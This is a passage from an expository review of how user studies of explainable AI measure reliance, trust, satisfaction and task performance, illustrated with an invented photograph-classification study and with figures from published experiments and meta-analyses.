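All of these measures except the agreement rate and the traditional over- and under-reliance rates require knowing what people would have answered without the AI. In a *judge-first* design, participants record that answer before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a design. In a *one-shot* design, such as Marusich and colleagues', participants see the case and the advice together and answer once. This is closer to how people use most AI tools and avoids the reluctance to switch that a first answer can cause.

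People are also more reluctant to switch to the AI's answer when they are confident in their own first answer. In a separate study of 27 people, Cohen and colleagues found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 percent lower odds of adopting the AI's conflicting answer. So a judge-first study of confident analysts might find much less switching than one of hesitant crowd workers, even if both groups understood the AI equally well.

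Fogliato and colleagues compared the two designs by asking people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. They found no clear difference in accuracy, false positive rates or false negative rates. Guo and colleagues caution that these similar results may not mean people used the advice equally well, because the best achievable scores differed between the two conditions.

A one-shot study can recover part of what it loses by adding a group that works without any AI. In the photograph study, people working alone make the same mistake as the AI on four of its eight errors (50 percent). If a one-shot group with highlights makes the same mistake on six of the eight (75 percent), the advice accounts for about 25 of those 75 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the group average, because researchers can't tell which participants the AI misled.

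Miller describes a third design, in which people decide whether to rely on an AI before they see its answer. Participants first gain experience with two AIs of different quality, then choose one of them to do each new task. Miller insists on varying the quality because researchers can't interpret a rise in reliance without knowing whether the AI was good enough to rely on, and a good explanation should lower reliance on a bad AI.

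For the photographs, the researchers could add random noise to a copy of the AI until it got only 24 of the 40 right. Participants would practice with both versions, and half of them would see highlights. They would then pick a version for each new photograph without seeing either version's answer or highlights. Participants who saw highlights in practice should pick the better version more often than those who didn't. If they don't, the highlights have not taught them which version to rely on, even if the highlights raised agreement during practice.

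## Measuring how well the task gets done

People in the invented photograph study followed the AI more often when they saw highlights, whether the AI was right or wrong. To find out whether this improved their results, the researchers have to measure task performance, which here means how many of the 40 photographs people end up classifying correctly.

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish success on the primary task, the user's own performance, and the performance of the work system, meaning the user, the AI and the task together. They admit that these levels overlap, because the user's performance depends partly on the AI.

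### What to record

For the primary task, "Metrics for Explainable AI" suggests counting successes within a fixed time, or dividing the number of tasks completed by the time spent. Suppose two groups each work through 40 photographs, taking 12 seconds per photograph without highlights and 15 with them. The group without highlights gets 31 right in eight minutes, or 3.9 a minute, and the group with highlights gets 32 right in ten minutes, or 3.2 a minute. The highlights raised accuracy but lowered efficiency, so researchers should report both.

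Timing people is better than asking them how long they took, because people absorbed in reading explanations may not notice how much time has passed. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists studies that recorded completion times, but also one that asked participants whether the AI "accelerated or slowed the workflow".

The user's performance includes how well they predict the AI's answers, on unusual cases as well as typical ones. Predicting the AI's answers well doesn't guarantee success on the primary task. Turek describes a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare in which radiologists saw examples explaining how an algorithm detects collapsed lungs. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself.

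The framework's suggested measures for the work system include controllability (how far users can get the outcome they intend) and correctability (how easily they can correct the AI). In the photograph study, participants can overrule an answer but can't influence how the AI treats the next photograph. To measure correctability, the researchers would have to let participants mark a missed truck, have the AI adjust, and count how many corrections it needs before it finds similar trucks. Turek's slides include a system of this kind, a self-driving car from the University of California, Berkeley, that takes advice as written rules. The advice improved both safety and users' trust.

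Hoffman and colleagues think that the most powerful and direct test of a work system may be how easy it is to get prospective users to adopt it. They mention that developers of early medical expert systems found that doctors would not accept a diagnosis on faith. But they also expect many users to adopt a system because of shallow explanations, so adoption can't show that a system works, though a system can't improve performance unless people adopt it. In the photograph study, the researchers could let people choose to do ten extra photographs with highlights, with the AI's answers alone, or unaided, and compare their choices with their scores.

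The 2018 report also proposes that a high correlation between satisfaction scores and the quality of users' mental models would reflect good performance by the work system. *Measures for explainable AI* rightly omits this proposal, because scores on two questionnaires or tests can be correlated even when the work goes badly.

### Trials to criterion

The DARPA teams worked on such different tasks that their accuracy figures were not comparable. A score of 80 percent might be poor for judging aerial photographs but excellent for simulated rescues. Hoffman and colleagues suggest choosing a satisfactory level of performance for each task, the *criterion*, and counting how many cases a user needs to reach it. These counts can be compared across systems because they all measure how much practice a user needs to do the job with the system. The report calls this a "level playing field".

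The comparison is only fair if the criteria are equally demanding. Because a rescue takes longer than a photograph, researchers should report the hours as well as the number of cases. They also need to guard against people passing by luck. Suppose the criterion in the photograph study is nine right answers in a block of ten. A person whose chance of being right stays at 80 percent has a 38 percent chance of passing any given block, and an 85 percent chance of passing at least one of four blocks. With a criterion of 18 out of 20, the chance of passing at least once over the same 40 photographs falls to 37 percent.

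Some people will never reach the criterion, and leaving them out would make a system look easier to learn than it is. Counting them as slower than everyone else and reporting the median avoids this problem, as long as more than half the group reaches the criterion.

### What to compare the pair with

Researchers can compare the performance of a user and an AI working together against that of the user alone, the AI alone, or the same pair without explanations. The photograph study provides all three baselines, because participants answer before seeing the AI's output.

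| Who decides | Photographs right, out of 40 | What a better score than this would show |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | 28 (70%) | the AI's help is useful |
| AI alone | 32 (80%) | the user adds something |
| User and AI, no highlights | 31 (77.5%) | the highlights add something |
| User and AI, highlights | 32 (80%) | |
| User and AI, perfect switching | 36 (90%) | |

The scores follow from the switching counts. Without highlights, people start with a score of 28, gain four by accepting right advice and lose one by accepting wrong advice. With highlights, they gain six and lose two.

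When a pair beats the better of its two members working alone, researchers call this *complementary performance*, or *synergy*. Neither group achieves it. When there are only two possible answers, and people keep any answer that the AI agrees with, the condition is simple:

pair's score − AI's score = wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected.

To beat the AI, users have to reject more wrong advice than right advice. Otherwise they would get at least as many photographs right by accepting everything. Wrong advice rejected minus right advice rejected is 3 − 4 = −1 without highlights and 2 − 2 = 0 with highlights.

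The gain of four photographs over working alone is real, but the pair does no better than the AI alone. The one-photograph gain from the highlights is not well established. If scores have a standard deviation of four photographs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between groups of 60 runs from about −0.4 to 2.4, which includes zero. Adjusting for each person's unaided score would narrow the interval, because some people are better at spotting vehicles than others.

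The comparison that matters most depends on whether the AI could be used alone. If the law requires a person to make the decision, it may be enough for a user working with the AI to outperform an unaided user. If an organization could automate the task, a human-AI pair that only matches the AI takes ten minutes of an analyst's time without improving accuracy.

A study can also measure the value of the AI's answer and of its explanation separately in the same person. Cohen and colleagues used a multi-stage design that reveals the prediction and the explanation separately. In the photograph study, participants would give a third answer after the highlight appears. This would require fewer participants, but people who have already answered twice may not want to change their minds again.

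### What the DARPA program found

Turek reports from the program's user studies that a task must be hard enough for explanations to help, but also that the mental effort of interpreting them can hinder performance. These findings are in tension because people doing a hard task may have little attention left for an explanation. Users preferred AI systems that explained their decisions, but that preference doesn't show that they performed better.

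The slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so they don't show how often explanations improved performance or by how much. They describe one case of apparent complementary performance, involving a Carnegie Mellon University tool for identifying "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger makes them give wrong answers. A person using the tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020.

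Explanation methods can also improve the AI. A Berkeley technique compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence it used in training, and corrects some mistakes. It raised accuracy on a set of bird photographs from 82.3 to 85.0 percent without any user involvement. Such improvements make complementary performance harder to achieve, because the AI alone is a stronger baseline.

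### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, researchers divide each difference between groups by the standard deviation of the scores to get an effect size. In the photograph study, an effect size of 0.5 would be a difference of two photographs out of 40.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 44 comparisons from nine articles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, with and without explanations. Two analyses from 2026 update them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covered 27 articles on classification tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered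 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, all on generative AI.

| Analysis | Compared with people alone | Compared with AI help without explanations | Compared with the better of person and AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | not calculated |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | not calculated | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| Haag, 2026 | 0.52 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | not calculated |
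| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | not calculated | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

All four analyses found that people do better with AI than without it, by roughly half a standard deviation or more. Explanations account for very little of that. Haag's estimate of 0.09 equals about a third of a photograph out of 40, and a study would need roughly 1,900 people per group to detect it reliably. Even this may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies that Haag rated as having a high risk of bias, for example from poor randomization, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

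A small average effect can hide large effects in both directions. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. One of the studies they pooled, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and colleagues, 2020), tested two tasks with 50 people per group. When participants predicted people's incomes, their average accuracy was 64 percent unaided, 70 percent with the AI's answer and 73 percent with an explanation as well. When they predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the figures were 63.7, 63.9 and 60.0 percent.

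Schemmer and colleagues also report that AI help with explanations improved performance on text (an effect of 0.72) but not on tables of data (0.01). This difference may be due to the tasks rather than the kind of data. In seven of the eight comparisons on tables, people had to predict what defendants would do, which is hard for people and AI alike. The eighth used the income task and had an effect of 0.78.

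The result in the last column depends heavily on whether the person or the AI is better alone. In the 2024 analysis, pairs beat the better member by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example of both outcomes with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 and the pair 90.

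They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but part of the difference is probably arithmetic. A person who is better than the AI only has to accept more right advice than wrong advice for the pair to do better than either would alone. A person who is worse than the AI has to meet the harder condition above, and each time they keep a wrong answer when the AI is right, the pair's score drops relative to the AI's. People in the photograph study faced this harder condition, since they were 70 percent accurate and the AI was 80 percent accurate.

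Vaccaro and colleagues concluded in 2024 that researchers might want to put less emphasis on explanations, which made no significant difference to how human–AI pairs performed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reply that most of the experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. They reexamined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether answers were right. Explanations were associated with a synergy of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it.

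The second figure is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval is −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the ones that gave it may have differed in other ways. Feedback is still a plausible explanation. Participants in the photograph study never learn the right answers, so its result might underestimate how much highlights could help analysts who do. A practice round on other photographs, with the answers revealed, would test the highlights more fairly.

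In the 2026 data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares different experiments, not the same AI with and without an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and treat the results as hypotheses. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Just 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes include a score for the AI alone, so most studies of people working with generative AI can't show whether the person added anything.

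### Where explanations helped

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports one of the clearest gains. Domain experts did real tasks from their field with an AI that gave either its prediction alone or its prediction with a heat map. In the manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower with the heat map. When errors are rare, a fivefold reduction can be a small absolute change, such as a fall from 5 percent to 1 percent, but a change of that size may still matter in quality control. The experts presumably knew what a real defect looks like, so they could check the area the heat map marked themselves.

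Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content exceeded a threshold. They scored 46.5 percent alone, 68 percent with the AI's answer and 74 percent with explanations. People are bad at this task, so they had plenty of room to improve, and explanations that showed similar examples made the AI's mistakes easier to notice. In Cohen and colleagues' study, readers could also check the model's arguments on law school questions.

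These tasks were hard enough to leave room for improvement, and people could check the explanation against the case itself or what they knew. That fits the program's finding about difficulty, but the pattern comes from a few successes, and no single experiment has established it by varying both difficulty and checkability. Some apparent successes also rest on weak evidence. The largest gain over AI help alone in the 2022 meta-analysis, 1.36, came from a study of insulin doses with 15 people in each explanation group, and the original comparison was not significant.

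A person and an AI working together can also outperform either one alone without an explanation. When Fügener and colleagues had people identify dog breeds, those who saw the AI's answers did better than both unaided people and the AI, and adding the AI's certainty made no detectable difference (79.9 and 80.1 percent accuracy). Bansal and colleagues also found that pairs outperformed people and the AI alone, but explanations helped no more than a simple confidence rating. A confidence score is therefore a useful comparison for teams planning to build more elaborate explanations.

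### Deciding what is good enough

These comparisons don't determine whether 32 out of 40 is good enough to put the system into use. The framework describes that as a matter of policy, so somebody has to decide how serious the errors are.

Suppose 20 of the 40 photographs contain a vehicle. The AI tends to miss trucks, while people tend to see vehicles that aren't there. The errors could then divide as follows.

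| Who decides | Missed vehicles | False alarms | Total errors | Best choice if one miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 6 | 2 | 8 | less than 1 false alarm |
| User and AI, highlights | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 to 2 false alarms |
| User and AI, no highlights | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 to 4 false alarms |
| User alone | 2 | 10 | 12 | more than 4 false alarms |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the pair without highlights has a weighted error total of 3 × 3 + 6 = 15, compared with 16 for the pair with highlights and 20 for the AI alone. With that weighting, the most accurate options are not the best ones. A commander searching for a convoy and an office that counts parked cars could rightly choose different systems from the same results, because the researchers can report the errors but can't decide how much each kind matters to the user.

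The system must also be able to meet the threshold. *Measures for explainable AI* raises the question of whether returns start to diminish at 90 percent or at 95. With this AI, even perfect switching gives only 90 percent, so a 95 percent requirement would rule it out however good the explanations were. Klein and colleagues quote a stakeholder who wanted success on 85 percent of key tasks at first use. That would mean getting 34 photographs right, and neither group gets that many.

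A policy should specify whether the threshold applies to the average or to each user. If scores with highlights average 32 with a standard deviation of four, about half of users score below 32 and about one in six score below 28, the average for people working unaided. The policy should also specify how certain the result has to be. With 60 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 31 to 33, so the true average could be below 32.

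A single threshold for the whole job may be too crude. Mueller and colleagues describe a proposal by Tate and colleagues to *license* AI systems, which means identifying which of a system's capabilities people may use in future. They add that some capabilities might be licensed only if the system can explain itself well enough. An organization could license the photograph AI for open ground, where it rarely fails, and require an analyst to examine every photograph of woodland before seeing the AI's answer.

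## How later studies combined the measures, and whether the results agree

A study that includes several of the framework's types of measure can check whether satisfied users also understand the AI, follow it when they should and do better work. Such studies are rare, partly because most papers on explainable AI don't include user studies.

### How many papers involve people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI from the last decade. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract that mentioned testing with people. The researchers read those papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original total, reported a study with people.

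The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "participants" or "user study", which is probably the most common name for this kind of research. A paper whose abstract said "we ran a user study with 200 participants" would have been counted as untested. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7 percent.

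Reviews of smaller samples found more evaluation with users. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh's team cites, surveyed 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five tested with users. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) cites a review of explainable agents and robots in which 59 percent of papers reported an informal user study and 9 percent a thorough evaluation with well-defined metrics. People who build robots may be more used to testing them on users. One in five is probably the best estimate for papers that propose a new explanation method.

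Some of these studies wouldn't help anyone judge an explanation. Of the 128 papers Suh's team counted, 13 don't say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Some asked participants only a yes-or-no question about whether they found the AI explainable.

### Which classes researchers measure

*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) sorts what researchers measure alongside trust into four groups: trust and reliance, understanding and mental models, satisfaction and usability, and task performance. These groups are close to the framework's classes, but there is no separate group for explanation goodness or curiosity.

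Reviews disagree about which class of measure researchers use most often. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), it is users' understanding, which studies frequently measure by asking people to rate it on a five- or seven-point scale. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (2024) reports that it is the system's effectiveness, at 37.7 percent, and that apart from task performance, researchers seldom measure what people do with an interface. The two reviews cover different studies and sort the measures differently, so we can't tell from them which class is most common.

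*An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* gives a rough idea of how often each kind of mental model measure is used. It lists ten works that ask people to rate their own understanding, six that test whether people can predict what the system will do, and five that explore mental models in people's own words. It also lists 14 works on satisfaction, most of which use a single statement about the whole system, such as "Overall, I am satisfied with the recommender system". Papers that report high satisfaction have therefore seldom measured what the Explanation Satisfaction Scale measures.

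Ratings probably dominate because they take seconds to collect, fit any system, and don't require researchers to know how the AI works. A mental model test needs cases where a wrong belief about the AI leads to a wrong prediction, and a reliance measure needs cases that the AI gets wrong. Measuring task performance also requires a real job, and only 7 percent of the studies in the same review concerned a particular application.

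The ratings that are easiest to collect can be hard to interpret. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* lists trust questions as broad as "Do you trust in AI?" In another study, participants judged whether an application "enhances my trust in AI predictions". Participants who had not also used it without explanations could only guess at the answer.

### Turning the process model into tests

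The IHMC team's diagram of the explanation process makes claims that a study can check if it measures more than one class. Four of its links would look like this in the photograph study:

| Link | What should happen | Scores to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction to mental model | people who find the highlights satisfying predict the AI better | Explanation Satisfaction Scale and prediction score |
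| Mental model to performance | people who predict the AI better get more photographs right | prediction score and correct final answers |
| Mental model to trust | people who know that the AI misses trucks under trees trust it less there | prediction score and trust in individual answers |
| Trust to reliance | people who report more trust switch to the AI's answer more often | XAI Trust Scale and switching rate |

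The simplest way to test whether two measures agree is to correlate them, which researchers should do separately within each condition. Suppose 60 people see real highlights and 60 see random ones. The real highlights raise both satisfaction and prediction scores by one standard deviation, but within each group the two scores are unrelated. If the researchers pool all 120 people, they will find a statistically significant correlation of 0.2 (p = 0.03) because the highlights improved both scores, even though the more satisfied people in each group understood the AI no better than the others.

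A real link between trust and switching can also look weaker than it is, because an average participant disagrees with the AI on only 12 photographs. If people's true switching rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 points, so about half the variance in the observed rates is noise. If the trust scale has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 between trust and switching would then appear as about 0.3.

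A correlation doesn't show that an explanation works *through* the mental model. For that, researchers use *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of an explanation into a part that passes through a middle variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. Earlier, the group with highlights predicted 12.6 of the AI's answers, the group without them predicted 12.4, and the highlights raised final scores from 31 photographs to 32. The analysis would then go as follows:

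1. Estimate the effect of the highlights on the mediator, which is 12.6 − 12.4 = 0.2 predictions.
2. Among people in the same group, estimate how many more photographs someone gets right for each extra correct prediction. Suppose it is 0.3.
3. Multiply the two. The indirect effect, through the mental model, is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 photographs.
4. Subtract this from the total effect of one photograph. The remaining 0.94 came by some other route.

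In this example, the other route is that people with highlights simply followed the AI more often. Researchers would also report a confidence interval for the indirect effect, usually by recalculating the effect on many random resamples of the participants.

The second step is weaker because the researchers assigned the highlights at random, but not the mental models. Careful people may both predict the AI better and judge photographs better, so 0.3 could overstate how much understanding the AI improves performance. Participants also make their predictions after judging all 40 photographs, although a mediator should come before the outcome. A stronger test would change the mediator directly, for example by telling half of each group that the AI misses trucks under trees and checking whether they judge more photographs correctly.

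The least informative correlation is between two questionnaires that people fill in together. If satisfaction and trust were unrelated, but differences in how readily people tick "agree" accounted for 30 percent of the variation in each score, the correlation would be 0.3, which is significant with 60 people (p = 0.02). Differences in mood or in general liking for AI would raise it further, as would similar wording in the two questionnaires. Pairing a questionnaire with a test or a record of what people did is safer.

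### When ratings and decisions favor different explanations

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the usual shortcuts, proxy tasks and subjective ratings, predict real decisions. It used the photographs of meals mentioned earlier. In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted whether the AI would say the fat exceeded a threshold. In the other, 102 people judged for themselves whether it did, 65 of them with the AI's answer and an explanation. The simulated AI was right on three out of four meals.

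People who got explanations saw two kinds, each for 12 meals. One kind showed four similar meals as examples, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. Participants rated single statements from 1 to 5, such as "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food." They also chose which of the two versions of the AI they trusted more.

| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
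|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Right answers when the AI erred | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Right answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |

People doing the prediction task performed equally well with both explanations but trusted the examples more. People doing the decision task trusted the ingredient lists more but caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People found that the ingredient lists took more effort, which they had to make in the prediction task but could skip in the decision task by accepting the AI's answer.

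The experiment is better evidence for the process model's link from trust to reliance than its title suggests. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a question wrong when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. With ingredient lists, people agreed with 52 percent of the AI's wrong answers and 81 percent of its right ones. With examples, the figures were 37 and 78 percent. Over a whole block of meals, people therefore agreed with the AI about 74 percent of the time with ingredients and 68 percent with examples. They trusted the ingredient version more and, as the model predicts, agreed with it more. Nothing in their ratings showed that the extra agreement was mostly with wrong answers.

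The difference in catching errors is also based on few cases. The AI erred on about three meals per block, and people caught 1.9 on average with examples and 1.4 with ingredients. Buçinca's team repeated both experiments with nearly the same setup and got the same main results, so chance is a less likely explanation.

Ratings and decisions were both better when people got explanations than when they saw only the AI's answers. People with explanations got more meals right and reported more trust (3.56 against 3.17) and better understanding (3.84 against 3.67). The gain in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 implies, because the test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, and only 19 of those people had no explanations.

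A third part of the study gives reason for caution about thinking aloud, one of the methods for drawing out mental models. Eleven people talked through their decisions, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention than they would in ordinary work.

In the Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, the link between ratings and test errors depended on how the rating was worded. People who rated the explanations as more helpful made smaller errors on the final test, and the link was slightly stronger for ratings of how well the practice section had prepared them (a correlation of −0.39). People therefore seem to have some idea of how much they have learned, at least once they have seen their test results. But their satisfaction with the AI agent was barely related to their errors (−0.07,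 indistinguishable from zero).

### When ratings mostly agree with each other

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation, in groups of about 36. The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. A virtual agent suggested answers and was right on nine of the 14 main questions. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and when the agent was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

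Afterwards, participants completed three questionnaires: the Jian trust scale, one about the agent's social qualities, and a new 30-item one about the explanations. Some of the 30 items came from the IHMC team's work and the System Causability Scale, and others were reversed versions of existing items.

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Explanation rating and trust | 0.56 |
| Explanation rating and the agent's social competence | 0.43 |
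| Explanation rating and correct answers | 0.15 |
| Trust and correct answers | about 0.15 |

The first two correlations are between questionnaires, and the last two compare a questionnaire with performance. Silva and colleagues argue that the link between explanation ratings and trust must be real because the two questionnaires share no questions. But people also rated the explanations higher when they found the agent kind and likeable, which has little to do with explanation quality. A good general impression of the agent could produce much of both correlations.

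Explanations did not raise average trust in the agent, which was 63.1 out of 84 in the group without them and 62.7 across the seven groups that had them. No group differed significantly from another in trust, accuracy or how often people accepted the agent's advice. The two groups with the best-rated explanations, which were counterfactuals and similar cases, did report the most trust. With 36 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

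Silva's team concludes that trust was unrelated to accepting advice, which would contradict the meal experiment. The evidence is indirect. The team reports that neither the type of explanation nor participants' ratings of it affected how often they accepted advice, but gives no correlation between trust and acceptance. The team had also told participants that a different agent answered each question, so it isn't clear which agent participants had in mind when they rated their trust.

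### What happens to the framework's scales in use

Recent studies that use the framework's satisfaction scale tend to pair it with a trust questionnaire, and less often with a test of what people know or do. Newen and colleagues used a German translation of the scale and found that the 100 people who had seen pictures of a classifier's uncertainty were about as satisfied as the 96 who had seen only accuracy figures (p = 0.25). The confidence interval makes a difference of more than about 0.3 points on the five-point scale unlikely, which is reasonably good evidence that the pictures added little satisfaction.

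For trust, they used an 11-item German questionnaire that resembles the Jian scale. They reworded the items to rate the explanation instead of the AI, as in "This explanation is trustworthy", and lost one item through a technical error. Trust did not differ between the groups. People who had seen the pictures reported slightly more mistrust, and the paper calls this difference significant although its p-value is 0.07.

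The same participants easily told a better classifier from a worse one when they rated two side by side. When shown only accuracy figures, they trusted a classifier with 90 percent validation accuracy more than one with 80 percent, by 0.58 points on a six-point scale. With the pictures, they trusted the classifier that showed less uncertainty more, by 0.60 points. People comparing two things directly notice differences that separate groups, each rating one thing, miss. But the study can't show whether the pictures would have helped anyone use a classifier well, because it didn't test prediction, reliance or performance.

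Abarca and colleagues added a measure of task success to the two questionnaires in their study of 20 people using a no-code tool. Between 80 and 100 percent of participants completed each task that involved explanations. To succeed at the main tasks, a participant had to display the explanation and interpret it aloud, but the published criterion doesn't require the interpretation to be correct. The completion rates therefore show that people could operate the tool, but not that they understood the model.

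The trust questionnaire in that study had ten items adapted from an existing scale for automation, with an alpha of only 0.60. Given that alpha and the satisfaction scale's 0.74, the two questionnaires would correlate at only about 0.67 even if they measured exactly the same thing. Overlapping items, however, would inflate any correlation. One satisfaction item asks whether the explanations let people judge when to trust the model, and one trust item asks whether explanations make that decision easier. The paper reports that explanations improved perceived predictability and confidence, but nobody used the tool without explanations, so there were no ratings for comparison.

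Studies of self-driving cars use similar combinations. Kaufman and Kirsh (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested how errors in a car's explanations affected 232 people in simulated driving. They measured comfort in relying on the car, preference for control, confidence in the car's ability, and satisfaction with the explanations. Comfort in relying is an attitude, and a passenger who reports little of it may stay in the car anyway. Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas (2023) reworded and extended the framework's trust items for cars, and found that their system's explanations increased trust.

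| Study | Satisfaction or explanation ratings | Trust ratings | Test or behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | single statements | single statement | predictions and decisions |
| Silva and colleagues | new 30-item questionnaire | Jian scale | correct answers and advice accepted |
| Shymanski and colleagues | three sets of three new statements | none | errors on a test |
| Newen and colleagues | eight-item scale, translated | reworded, one item lost | none |
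| Abarca and colleagues | eight-item scale, reworded | ten adapted items | completing tasks in the tool |

No two of these studies used the same instruments in the same form. If one finds a link between satisfaction and performance and another doesn't, the cause may be a difference in the explanations or in the questionnaires.

### Should subjective measures give way to performance?

One response to these results is that ratings mislead and researchers should measure performance instead. Some of the strongest support comes from an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that Buçinca's team cites. People trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A team that chose explanations by their trust scores would have picked the misleading ones.

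Researchers sometimes make this case more strongly than the people who first made it. Shymanski's team says the meal study argues that people evaluating human-AI teams should not use subjective measures or tests of mental models. But the meal study calls ratings of trust and preference "valuable and informative" and recommends using them alongside performance measures. Shymanski's team draws a similar conclusion from its own data, that nobody should rely on ratings without objective measures.

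The evidence supports these milder conclusions better. The prediction task in the meal study was objective, since a computer could mark every answer, but it still missed the difference that mattered. Unlike real use, the task forced people to study the explanation, which suggests that closeness to the real decision matters as much as objectivity. However, participants could see the explanation while they predicted. A prediction task without explanations, like the one in the photograph study, tests what people have learned about the AI and might have given a different result.

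Overall performance can also hide the effects of explanations. In the meal study, overall accuracy was about 74 percent with examples and 73 percent with ingredients, and the difference appeared only when the researchers looked separately at the meals the AI got wrong. In the study of eight groups, accuracy didn't differ detectably. From accuracy alone, the researchers couldn't have known whether the explanations were useless, unread, or helpful in ways that canceled out.

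The other response is that the classes measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. The IHMC team built the framework on roughly this view. The trust ratings in the meal study fit it well. They tracked how often people went along with the AI, which trust should affect, but there was no reason to expect them to show whether the AI deserved that trust.

Satisfaction has less support. Buçinca's team suggests that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to an AI and its explanations when they have a choice. People in these experiments had little choice because they had to finish the task with the system they were given, so the studies couldn't test what may be the best use of satisfaction ratings. Most participants in the three larger studies with performance measures were also lay people recruited online, and Shymanski's team notes evidence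 that ratings mean more when they come from experts in the task.

This second response can also be used too freely. If every disagreement between two scores means that they measure different things, no result could show that a measure is useless. And if several questionnaires mostly record one general impression, as the correlations in the study of eight groups suggest they might, three good ratings are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

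Researchers can avoid this by writing down beforehand what each score should predict. In the photograph study, the satisfaction score should predict who asks for highlights when people can choose how to judge ten extra photographs. The trust score should predict how often people switch to the AI's answer, and the prediction score should predict whether they switch at the right moments. If several studies large enough to detect a link between satisfaction and choosing highlights found none, a team could reasonably stop asking about satisfaction.
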